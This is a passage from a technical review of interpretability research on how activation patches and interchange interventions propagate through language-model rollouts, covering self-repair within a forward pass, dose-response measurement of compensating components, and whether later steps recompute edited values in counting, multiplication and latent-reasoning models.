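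- When the original noise is lost, Ravfogel and colleagues reconstruct a plausible set from the text. They draw a score for the token that was written, draw lower scores for all the others, and subtract the model's own scores to get the noise.

Shared noise is least useful where the two texts have diverged. If the patched run inserts one extra word, the noise that helped choose a number in the original run may line up with a comma in the patched one. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, which is that reusing noise favours the token seen before, even if its meaning has changed. In their example, an agent in a text game picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In another scene option 2 means facing a lion, and the token-level method makes that choice more likely. They propose holding fixed a description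 of the action, such as "cautious", instead of the token. For a running total, the comparable step would be to match runs by their current total, however they phrase it.

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of interventions. They edited GPT2-XL's weights to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated unrelated continuations of up to 25 tokens with the same sampling noise. The continuations still changed, by an edit distance of 10–15% of their length. They observe that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly as the text continues. But a weight edit acts at every step, so these figures do not measure how far the effect of a single patch would spread.

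### Greedy decoding and the first different token

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but two runs that start almost identically can still diverge. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added tiny random vectors to the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that enter the bottom layer) in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and compared the resulting greedy rollouts.

About 90% of pairs followed one pattern. At first both runs wrote the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Eventually the disturbance changed the outcome of a close choice between two tokens. From then on the runs read different text, and their states soon jumped apart. A smooth exponential curve, the usual signature of chaos, fitted this poorly, so the team also counted the tokens before the first disagreement, which they call the first-divergence time.

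They also limited how far back the model could attend. With very short windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never diverged within the generation limit, because the perturbed prompt left the window while both runs were still writing the same tokens. With long windows, they diverged after a delay. A small change can therefore persist without altering the output as long as later steps can access it, and disappear if they lose access before it changes a token. The rollout results come from one small model, and the window lengths that prevented divergence depended on the size of the perturbation.

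A change in the text is a poor measure of success in patching experiments, because almost any patch may change the wording eventually. Experimenters should therefore compare the patch with random disturbances of the same size. They should also score the quantity that the explanation is about, since two runs can phrase step 4 quite differently and both write 26.

### What returning does to the arithmetic

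A simple model shows how much depends on whether runs can come back. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real network. At each step, a run that is on the predicted course leaves it with probability $a$, and a run that is off course returns with probability $b$. If every run starts on course, the share still (or again) on course after $t$ steps is

$$q_t=\frac{b}{a+b}+\frac{a}{a+b}\,(1-a-b)^t$$

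With $a=0.01$ and no returns, the share is $0.99^t$. Half the runs have left after 69 steps, and about 13% remain after 200. With the same chance of leaving but $b=0.1$, the share settles near 91% and is already at 92% after 20 steps.

Some scores stay low even when runs return. With $b=0.1$, an IIA that requires every token to match would still be 13% after 200 steps, while an IIA computed at step 200 alone would be 91%. A large gap between the two suggests that runs leave and come back.

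Robotics researchers met the same arithmetic in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that mistakes compound, because one wrong action can bring the program into situations the expert never demonstrated. If the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, its total cost over $T$ steps obeys

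$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the program, $\pi^*$ the expert, and each step costs at most 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the program is lost from then on, it pays for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up all possible first errors gives a cost of at most about $\epsilon T^2$, and never more than $T$.

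In the illustration with $b=0$, the expected number of steps off course is 0.5 in a run of 10 steps and 2.0 in a run of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number. By 200 steps it is 114, and growth has slowed because most runs are already off course. With $b=0.1$, the number at 200 steps is 17, and doubling the length only doubles it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a linear bound of this kind, $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to $J$ if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is.

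The difference between the two error rates also applies to language models. In the quadratic bound, $\epsilon$ is measured under teacher forcing, where each step follows someone else's correct actions rather than the model's own. A 1% error rate on forced text therefore guarantees very little about a free rollout of 200 steps. But the bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show whether a given model's errors will compound.

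A model that goes back to 18 and 20 after the swap has recovered in the ordinary sense, but this counts as a departure from the predicted course in the interchange test. A model that is better at undoing mistakes may therefore have a lower IIA.

The illustration also assumes a constant chance of leaving, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often changes. In their task, which closely resembles the running total, the model receives a word at each turn, looks up its number in a list and adds that number to a sum. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Even with a flawless history, accuracy at that turn was lower than at the start, so length alone also reduced accuracy. Larger models were just as susceptible to their past errors, but models that reason before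 answering were not affected.

A successful swap could trigger the same problem. If the model carries 20 forward, its text accumulates totals that contradict the list and look like errors. A susceptible model may then start adding incorrectly, even though the early steps of the run confirmed the explanation. This remains an inference, because Sinha and colleagues changed text and did not patch activations.

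### Is it easier to derail a run than to repair it?

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, argues that a single patch easily turns a correct run into a hallucination (a fluent but false statement), while turning a hallucination back into a correct run takes repeated patching. If so, a failed patch might reflect the direction the experimenter chose more than a flaw in the explanation being tested.

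The study, published in April 2026, used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts and labelled each completion correct, hallucinated or other by searching for expected phrases. On 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. For example, it completed a sentence about the capital of Myanmar sometimes with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon, the former capital.

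For eight of these prompts, Akarlar copied the residual-stream state at the newest token from a hallucinated run into a correct one, or the other way round, and let the model continue. Each combination of layer, step and direction had 24 trials, three per prompt.

| Patch | Correct run becomes hallucinated | Hallucinated run becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 28 layers, one step | 87.5% (layer 20) | 33.3% (layer 24) |
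| Average over all layers, one step | 68.5% | 16.0% |
| Layer 20, one step, in the test of longer patches | 58.3% | 12.5% |
| Layer 20, four steps in a row | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| State from a correct run on another prompt | not reported | 12.5% |
| State from another hallucinated run | not reported | 12.5% |
| No patch, prompt sampled again | not reported | 10.4% |

The best correction rate differs from the unpatched rate (p = 0.025) and from the rate for a correct state taken from another prompt (p = 0.056). Akarlar interprets the pattern as two basins of attraction, regions that draw nearby states in, with the hallucination basin easy to enter and hard to leave.

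The averages across layers, 68.5% and 16.0%, summarize the results better than the headline figures, 87.5% and 33.3%, which are the highest of 28 noisy measurements. If every layer's true rate equaled the average in the table, the best layer would still match or exceed the headline figure in more than half of such sweeps, in either direction. The spread across layers is also no larger than chance would produce with 24 trials per layer. Repeating the same corruption patch at layer 20 and step 1 gave 58.3%, compared with 87.5% in the layer sweep. Akarlar acknowledges that the sweep does not correct for testing many layers and calls the best-layer results exploratory.

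The averages still look lopsided, but they need different baselines. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% of unpatched reruns that were correct. The relevant baseline for corruption is how often unpatched reruns hallucinate, which the paper doesn't report for the eight patched prompts, though its appendix allows an estimate. Across the 27 prompts that produced both correct and hallucinated completions, the model hallucinated in 297 of 540 unpatched completions, or 55%. The rate was probably higher for the eight patched prompts, given how rarely the model got them right. Among the 27, the eight prompts with the fewest correct completions had 16% correct and between 74% and 81% hallucinated, depending on how a tie for eighth place is broken. If the patched prompts were similar, their average corruption rate of 68.5% would be no higher than the hallucination rate without any patch.

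That comparison may be too harsh. If the patched runs kept the first token of the correct run, they started with an advantage that a fresh sample lacks, and they might seldom have gone wrong even without the patch. The right control is to restart the same correct runs from the same point without patching and count the hallucinations. It would also help to patch in a state from a second correct run, or to reuse the sampling noise so that each patched run can be compared with its unpatched version. Without such controls, the asymmetry is unproven. Corruption succeeded at a similar rate, between 58% and 67%, at every step Akarlar tried, which is a little suspicious because a background rate of hallucination could also be similar at every step.

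The evidence that correction needs sustained patching is also weak. Patching four steps instead of one raised the number of corrected runs from 3 to 8 out of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). In a separate sweep, patching only step 1 at the same layer corrected 29.2% of runs, close to the 33.3% corrected by patching four steps.

Even a real asymmetry would not require basins in the space of hidden states. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that the state of a text-generating model is its whole context. The context grows with every token, so a run never returns to an earlier state, and claims about attractors are really about some summary of the recent text. A simpler explanation of the Myanmar example is that "Yangon" stays in the context once the model has written it, and patching one later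 state does not remove it. The runs also separate exactly when their first tokens differ, as we would expect if the written token were the main cause of the separation.

### One step after a steering pulse

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) measured how much of a brief disturbance remains at the next token. The experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16 for one token and then stopped, using a vector built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Constant steering raises a separate question, because a model may recover while the steering continues.

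Morise ran the pulse at four positions in each of 200 texts. In one condition the prepared text continued unchanged, and in the other the model's own choice replaced the prepared token at the steered step. At several layers, Morise recorded which autoencoder features were active and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between their distribution and that of a target set of questions.

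Within the steered step, the effect was clear at every layer measured, up to layer 31. Morise concludes that little of the shift carries over to the next step, and that steering has to be repeated at each step to last. The next step's reading at layer 16 at first seemed to show an almost equally strong effect, but each reading pooled four tokens, so it still included the steered one. Replacing the one token also made hardly any difference to the next step's reading.

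The architecture explains part of this result. Attention reads from the layer below, so a change to the output of layer 16 can reach later positions only from layer 17 upwards. The method suggests that Morise added the vector where the layer-16 autoencoder reads. If so, with the text held fixed, the next token's state at layer 16 could not have changed, and its apparent response would come entirely from the overlap. A test of the cached route would have to read a higher layer at the next step and leave the steered token out of the pooling.

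The condition with the model's own token does not have this problem, since a new token enters at the bottom layer. But it compares averages over many texts, and a replaced token could have a large effect in a few of them without moving the average much. The result is therefore good evidence that a single pulse does not shift the general character of the following states, but weaker evidence about a patch to one specific variable. In the SCIT experiments on small latent-reasoning models, swapping cached values did transfer another problem's answer, although the effects of some swaps in such models fade over the later steps.

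## How do other components make up for a change within a single forward pass?

A patch can lose much of its effect before the model has generated another token. Components in later layers read the changed state, so their outputs change too. If those changes push the answer back towards the original, researchers call this self-repair.

Most of the evidence comes from ablation, which means overwriting a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as

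$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

A logit is a token's raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. A component's direct effect (DE) is the amount that the component itself adds to the correct token's logit. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

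Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across the effect in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while tracing how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Three "name mover" heads copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the team ablated them, other heads that normally contributed little, which the team called backup name movers, began to copy the name. The team also found two negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely even in an undisturbed run.

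In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and saw a later attention layer increase its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score (its logit), also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was one earlier guess at why models learn such backups.

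Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The rest of the model usually made up for only part of the head's lost effect, but sometimes for more than all of it, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. By a rough estimate, 30% of this repair came from layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Ablation tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. They thought it unlikely that a single explanation covers all repair, and warned that some apparent repair may be a side effect of pushing the model into states that no input produces.

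### Switched on by damage, or opposing all along

McGrath and colleagues had already described two mechanisms that can look the same in an ablation experiment. A later component may switch on only when an earlier one fails. Or it may always subtract part of the earlier component's signal, so it subtracts less once that signal is gone.

Suppose the earlier component normally writes +1 in favour of the right answer, but writes 0 after an ablation and −1 after a swap with an input that has the opposite answer. The table compares a later component that always subtracts 70% of this signal with one that writes 0.7 whenever the signal is missing or wrong.

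| Signal | Subtracting component | Sum | Switching component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (undisturbed) | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 0 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 (swapped) | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

The ablation raises each component's output by 0.7, so both get the same self-repair score. Telling them apart requires data from the undisturbed run and from interventions of several strengths.

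### The dose axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that much of what looks like self-repair is standing opposition. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) to judge factual statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

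In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that supported the right verdict on both kinds of statement. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x')-a(x)$, the dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

At +1 the neuron keeps its own value, at −1 it takes its partner's value, and at 0 it takes the value halfway between them. The −1 setting is an ordinary interchange intervention on the core.

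Any ablation is also a dose on this axis, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the prompt and 2 on the partner, then setting it to zero on the prompt is a dose of −2, which overshoots a full swap. Setting it to zero on the partner prompt is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average gives a dose closer to 0, but not for every prompt. For one of GPT-2 Small's name movers, the dose was outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs. Uneven doses like these could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

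### Measuring a later component inside the disturbed run

To find out what a later component $r$ contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to dose $\lambda$ on the prompt and record the margin.
2. They set the core to the same dose on the partner prompt, counted from that prompt's own activation, and record the value of $r$.
3. They go back to the first prompt, with the core still at dose $\lambda$, give $r$ the recorded value, and record the margin again.

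The drop in margin between steps 1 and 3 is $E_r(\lambda)$. It is positive if $r$ was supporting the right answer and negative if $r$ was opposing it. Between −1 and +1, it roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

At dose 0 the core has the same value on both prompts, so $\mathrm{own}_r$ reflects only information that reaches $r$ by other routes. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how $r$ responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call $r$ a relay if the slope is positive and a counterweight if it is negative.

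One Qwen neuron has an $\mathrm{own}_r$ of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The line predicts contributions of −2.95 in the undisturbed run and −0.63 after a full swap, and the measured values were about −2.9 and −0.5. An ablation study would count this neuron as repairing the damage, although it worked against the right answer in both cases. A Gemma neuron did switch from opposing the right answer in the undisturbed run to supporting it after the swap.

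### How well the line fits

The team tested 81 directions downstream of the cores. Most of these directions were single neurons. The team had selected all 81 from the weights alone, by whether they make words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong" more or less likely. Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. That proportion applies only to components selected this way.

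The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements, then tested doses of +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new results with about a sixth of the misfit, though it hardly changed the estimated slopes. Beyond a full swap, most responses level off and the lines no longer fit.

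The smoothness counts against a component that stays inactive until some threshold and then jumps, but it isn't conclusive. Each point averages 478 to 598 prompt pairs, so the average could also look like a line if a component switched on at different doses for different prompts. The undisturbed runs are better evidence, because the components that counteract the change most strongly already opposed the right answer there, which an inactive backup would not do.

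Two further checks suggest that the slopes reflect the trained network and not just the method. First, the slope tended to be steeper when what the core writes more closely matched what a later component reads, computed from the weights alone (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but this match tracked the components' undisturbed effects about equally well. Second, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components the team audited, and at most 0.6% at a full swap. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because a swap replaces the signal instead of deleting it and so doesn't have to shrink the residual stream.

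### Back to the backup heads

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, with two of the name movers as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit lie in higher layers, where the swap can reach them. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the seven backup heads within reach. One of the negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The result depends partly on including the undisturbed run as a dose. Without it, two of the seven heads that followed the law no longer had a reliable slope, while a head in a lower layer, which the swap cannot reach, appeared to have one.

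The team concludes that the backup seen in 2022 was the release of a coupling that was active all along. This may be right, but a negative slope doesn't show that a head opposed the answer in the undisturbed run. A head with $\mathrm{own}_r=0.1$ and $\gamma_r=-0.1$ contributes nothing at +1 and 0.1 at 0, just as a backup would. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant components. Its method therefore removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much this increases the effect of ablating each one.

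Doses slightly above +1 would also help here, because strengthening the core's signal should push this head's contribution below zero if the coupling is always active, but leave it at zero if the head is a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues did not go above +1, and they say their results do not rule out components that activate only under ablation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) estimated how much different parts of the model contribute to repair on the same kind of sentence in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They set the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL to zero, and the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed most of the remainder. Each head was either intact or zeroed, so the 0.51 could come from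 components that switch on, components that always respond in proportion to the change, or both.

Repair also shrank with model size. After a loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model recovered about 0.55, more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. This was partly because the larger model suppressed the correct name less to begin with, by 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smaller model. If this pattern holds beyond one task, self-repair within a pass may distort experiments on large models less than the early work on small ones suggests.

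### What the two readings mean for an interchange intervention

Suppose other routes add a fixed 0.5 to each sum in the table, in favour of the original answer. The full swap then reduces the margin from 0.8 to 0.2 with the subtracting component, and from 1.5 to 0.2 with the switching component. Both margins stay positive, so the answer doesn't change, and an explanation that predicts a flip is wrong in both cases.

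Only the failure with the subtracting component shows that the claim that the patched signal determined the answer was wrong. That component opposes the signal just as strongly before the swap as after it, so the signal's net influence in the undisturbed run was only 0.3, less than the 0.5 from other routes. The switching component was inactive in the undisturbed run, where the signal supplied 1.0 of the 1.5. The explanation therefore described the normal computation well, and the intervention itself created the opposition. Such a component would be one of the hidden pathways that make off-distribution states misleading. Intermediate doses can distinguish the two cases, so they are a possible check after a failed test.

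Standing opposition cannot stop a swap from working if all the relevant information passes through the patched part. In that case, the swap in the table turns 0.3 into exactly −0.3. Standing opposition matters when other routes also carry the answer, because it weakens the patched part's effect relative to theirs.

In the true/false experiment, the average verdict was still right in all four models after a full swap of the core, so an interchange test that predicted a reversal would have failed on average. The swap reduced the margin by 53–57%, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries more than half of the effect. But a full swap reverses the core's signal rather than removing it, so swapping a core that carried the entire verdict would reduce the margin by 200%. If the margin changes linearly with the core's signal, these cores carry a little over a quarter of it. The verdict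 probably survived mainly because most of the information travelled outside the core.

### From one answer token to a rollout

All of these experiments measure the model's prediction at a single position, and Ahmad and colleagues name generative tasks as an open question. In the running-total example, an experimenter would first have to find the units that carry the total at step 3, then move them in stages from their values for 12 to their values for 20. Unlike a true/false verdict, a total has more than two possible values. In that case, the dose under the linear law depends on which component is reading the total, so a slope measured between 12 and 20 may not apply between 12 and 15.

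The experimenter would also have to measure each later component's contribution at steps 3, 4 and 5. With the original text forced, the measurements at steps 4 and 5 would show whether components at new positions oppose the patched value when they read it from the cache. Nobody has yet shown that a component keeps the same slope from one position to the next, or that opposition at one token continues at the next.

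Compensation within a single forward pass could determine the rest of a rollout, because a small change in logits can change which token the model writes. Suppose the patch alone would put "20" ahead of "12" by 0.4 logits, but other components shift the difference back by 0.6. With greedy decoding, the model then writes "12" at step 3, and every later step reads the original total. Someone who scored only the final answer might conclude that a later step had added up the list again. Recording the logits of both totals at step 3 would show that "12" was already ahead there.

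## When do later steps recompute the value that was changed?

A patch can take effect in the forward pass where it is applied and still change nothing at the next step, because the model may recompute the original value from the context. Whether it does depends on which information is still available to later steps and which the model learned to rely on in training.

### Three programs for one counting task

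The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained only to count. Grant, Goodman and McClelland adapted a task from research on people whose language has no number words. The network reads between 1 and 20 "demo" tokens and then a trigger token. It must then write one response token for each demo token, followed by an end token. No token names a number. They compared two kinds of recurrent network (GRUs and LSTMs) with two-layer transformers, and analysed networks that solved the task more than 99% of the time.

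At least three programs produce the right output:

- Up-Down keeps one count. It adds 1 for each demo token, subtracts 1 for each response token and stops at 0.
- Up-Up keeps separate counts of demo and response tokens and stops when they are equal.
- The context-distributed program keeps no count. At every step it assigns +1 to each demo token and −1 to each response token so far, adds them all up afresh, and stops when the sum is 0.

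Experimenters can distinguish these programs by intervening on the network. Suppose a network has read one demo token and the trigger, and has written one response token. Its count is 0, so it should stop. If the experimenter replaces that count with the count from a run that has just read three demo tokens, a network that uses Up-Down should write three more response tokens. The context-distributed program has no stored count to replace, so the comparable intervention changes the value that a single token contributes to the sum.

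The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a version of the task with three kinds of demo token. The team found each variable using distributed alignment search (DAS) with a rotation.

| Network | Count (Up-Down) | Demo count (Up-Up) | Response count (Up-Up) | Value of one token (context-distributed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.946 | 0.481 | 0.417 | not reported |
| LSTM | 0.993 | 0.542 | 0.537 | not reported |
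| Transformer without position information | 0.111 | not reported | not reported | 0.882 |
| Transformer with rotary position information | 0.127 | not reported | not reported | 0.800 |

The recurrent networks behave as if they carry a single running count. The transformers fail the test for such a count almost completely, but they usually respond as predicted when the value of one token changes.

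A low score can also mean that the search was too narrow. When a GRU had to use the same token for demo and response, the rotation found a count with an IIA of only 0.370, but a search over all invertible linear maps of a certain form reached 0.991. The drawback is that the wider search also raised the GRU's Up-Up scores in the table to more than 0.91. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a flexible linear map can convert one description into the other. The transformers' low count scores alone therefore don't rule out a carried count that DAS missed.

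### Why a swapped state leaves the transformer on course

Grant, Goodman and McClelland avoided having to search for a direction by swapping the transformer's entire state after the first layer. For example, a run with three demo tokens and one response token should write two more. It receives the state from a run that also has three demo tokens but has already written two responses, and so needs only one more. If the state carried the count, the patched run would stop one token early. But transformers with rotary position information continued as they would have without the swap in 96.4% of cases, and in 94.9% on a version of the task with filler tokens, which prevent the model from inferring the count from position.

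The paper's appendix explains why one swap is enough to replace a count passed between steps in a two-layer model. Layer 1's attention is the first operation that can bring in information from other positions, and layer 2's is the last. A count that one step passes to the next must therefore be in the state between the two, so replacing that whole state would have replaced the count. The later steps stayed on course because they read the demo and response tokens again, and the swap had altered the state at only one position.

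This argument doesn't extend directly to a 40-layer model, which has many places to pass a value along, so a swap at one layer can miss a count carried at another.

A network that recomputes a value still responds to interventions on what it rereads. Suppose a run has three demo tokens and two response tokens, so the sum is 1 and one more response is due. Giving the last response token the value of a demo token changes its contribution from −1 to +1, so the sum becomes 3 and the model should write three more responses. In the transformers with rotary position information, IIA for such changes was 0.935 with the filler tokens and 0.800 without them. The team takes the lower figure as a sign that the models without filler tokens partly relied on position.

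In a simplified one-layer transformer without position information, they could change the tally directly. The attention output at a response token is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$ and $s_i$ is the weight it gets before normalization. Every demo token adds the same term to the numerator, and so does every response token. Adding one extra response term to the numerator and its weight to the denominator has the same effect as writing another response token. This shifted the point at which the model stopped, with 100% accuracy.

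Even in the GRUs, where the running count is the right explanation, IIA fell fairly smoothly as the counts grew and as the gap between the old and new counts widened. A failed swap between 12 and 20 is therefore weaker evidence against a running count than a failed swap between 12 and 13.

### Written numbers are usually carried forward

Unlike the counting transformers, which never write down their count, a model trained on worked solutions writes out its intermediate values, and reading them back can help with later steps.

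Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply digit by digit with carries, in a fixed written format, and then add up the partial products. In problems with two four-digit factors, they replaced one number in the model's working with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. For example, when they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the result of that line changed from 59451 to 59471, as it should with the new carry.

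| Result of the edit | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the simulated result | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Model takes a shortcut | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Partial products added up wrongly | 767 | 7.7% |
| Partial product contradicts its own digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Partial product copied wrongly | 6 | 0.1% |
| Other errors | 56 | 0.6% |

The shortcuts mostly occur when one of the factors is 0 or 1. In the line for 7967 × 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as intended, but the model then gave the same result for the line as before, without comment. It appears to have copied 7967 from the problem instead of assembling the line from its digits.

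Recomputation takes little computation in this case, since the model only has to copy a number and add zeros. For most other digits, it would have to redo several multiplications and carries before writing the result. Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the model can compute between two tokens, using the task of finding the path with the largest sum through a 5 × 5 grid of numbers. They merged neighbouring intermediate results so that each step could require three comparisons and additions instead of one. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the hidden states, could still recover values of one or two digits, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero for larger values. This small model therefore had little capacity to redo several steps without writing them out.

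The 73.8% may still overstate how often the model calculates with the changed number. Some edits changed the final result at the end of the working, where the model only had to copy it into the answer, and the published breakdown doesn't separate these cases. It also doesn't show how many failed runs ended on the original product, so a run counted as an addition error could have returned to the right answer or made a mistake because of the unusual numbers.

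Whether later steps recompute a changed value also depends on the model's training. This model was trained on worked solutions in which every line was consistent, so its training never required it to check a carry. Changed numbers affected later steps even more often on the grid problem, which has a simpler format. Models with broader training sometimes detect such an edit and write out a correction.

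### A copy elsewhere, or a position that never mattered

Models that reason in hidden vectors leave no written value to edit. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small transformer with CODI, a method that compresses written reasoning into a fixed number of hidden vectors, here six, between a start marker and an end marker. The task was

$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}x_t+1 \pmod{50}$$

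With three inputs, the model needs the intermediate value $s_2$ to get the answer $s_3$. Liang and Pan paired problems that had the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$ and different answers. They then replaced the state at one position in one problem with the state from the other, the donor, and recorded how often the model gave the donor's answer.

In a separate test, the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to the six hidden steps or the two markers. Accuracy on problems the model normally solved fell from 100% to 3.8%. They then restored attention to one position at a time.

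| Position | Answer becomes the donor's after a swap | Accuracy when only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Hidden step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Hidden step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Hidden step 3 | not reported | 94% |
| Hidden step 4 | not reported | 80% |
| Hidden step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Hidden step 6 | none | 28% |
| End marker | none | 4% |

The swap results alone allow two explanations for step 5. The model may already have copied $s_2$ to several places, so changing one late copy makes no difference, or step 5 may never have mattered for the answer. Linear probes could read $s_2$ almost perfectly at all six hidden steps, but this doesn't show that the model used the value at those steps.

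The blocking test supports the explanation that several steps hold copies of the value. When step 5 was the only unblocked source, the model solved 47% of the problems, compared with 3.8% when every source was blocked. So step 5 holds a usable copy, but a swap there leaves the copies at steps 1 to 4 intact. By contrast, a swap at the start marker nearly always works, even though the answer position can use almost nothing from the marker directly. All six hidden steps come after the marker, so the donor's value can spread to each of them.

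Some doubt remains, because blocking eight positions creates a situation that never occurred in training, and the model might use step 5 only when it has nothing else. Swapping steps 1 to 4 together, and then steps 1 to 5, could settle this. If step 5 normally contributes, the second swap should produce the donor's answer more often than the first.

### Patching all the hidden steps at once

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) patched hidden steps jointly in GPT-2 models trained with CODI or with Coconut, a related method that feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. They ran each model on a problem with a different answer and, at chosen positions, replaced its states with those from the original problem. In arithmetic, restoring a single hidden step brought back only a little of the original behaviour. Restoring all of them together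 had the strongest effect of any site tested in the CODI and Coconut models, even though the prompt still contained the other problem. This pattern could arise if the model stored copies of the value at several positions, or if it split the value into parts across positions.

On a task that required following links in a graph, swapping in the hidden steps restored nothing, while swapping in the prompt positions restored almost everything. The same models also didn't need hidden steps on this task. Removing them lowered Coconut's accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%, compared with a drop from 35.7% to 7.7% in arithmetic. A failed swap at a hidden step therefore means different things on the two tasks. In the graph task, the model can apparently get the answer from the prompt alone.

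Aswal and colleagues warn that this result doesn't prove the hidden steps had no effect when present, since other circuits may take over after their removal. They also amplified the components of the hidden steps to which the loss was most sensitive, by factors of up to 100. In two of the four models, large factors changed answers in the graph task more often than amplifying random directions by the same amount, which they take as evidence of a small but real influence. But a hundredfold increase creates a state far outside the normal range, so its effect is weak evidence about an ordinary run.

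The most useful control is a model trained on the same schedule as Coconut that receives learned "pause" tokens instead of its own hidden states. Earlier researchers had found signs of a search in Coconut's hidden steps, where probability was spread over several candidates and then concentrated on the right one. The pause-token model showed the same pattern. In arithmetic, its hidden positions matched intermediate results from the written solution more often than CODI's did. A readable value at each step therefore doesn't show that the step calculated it from the previous value, because later positions may have calculated it from the prompt.

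### Influence that jumps over steps

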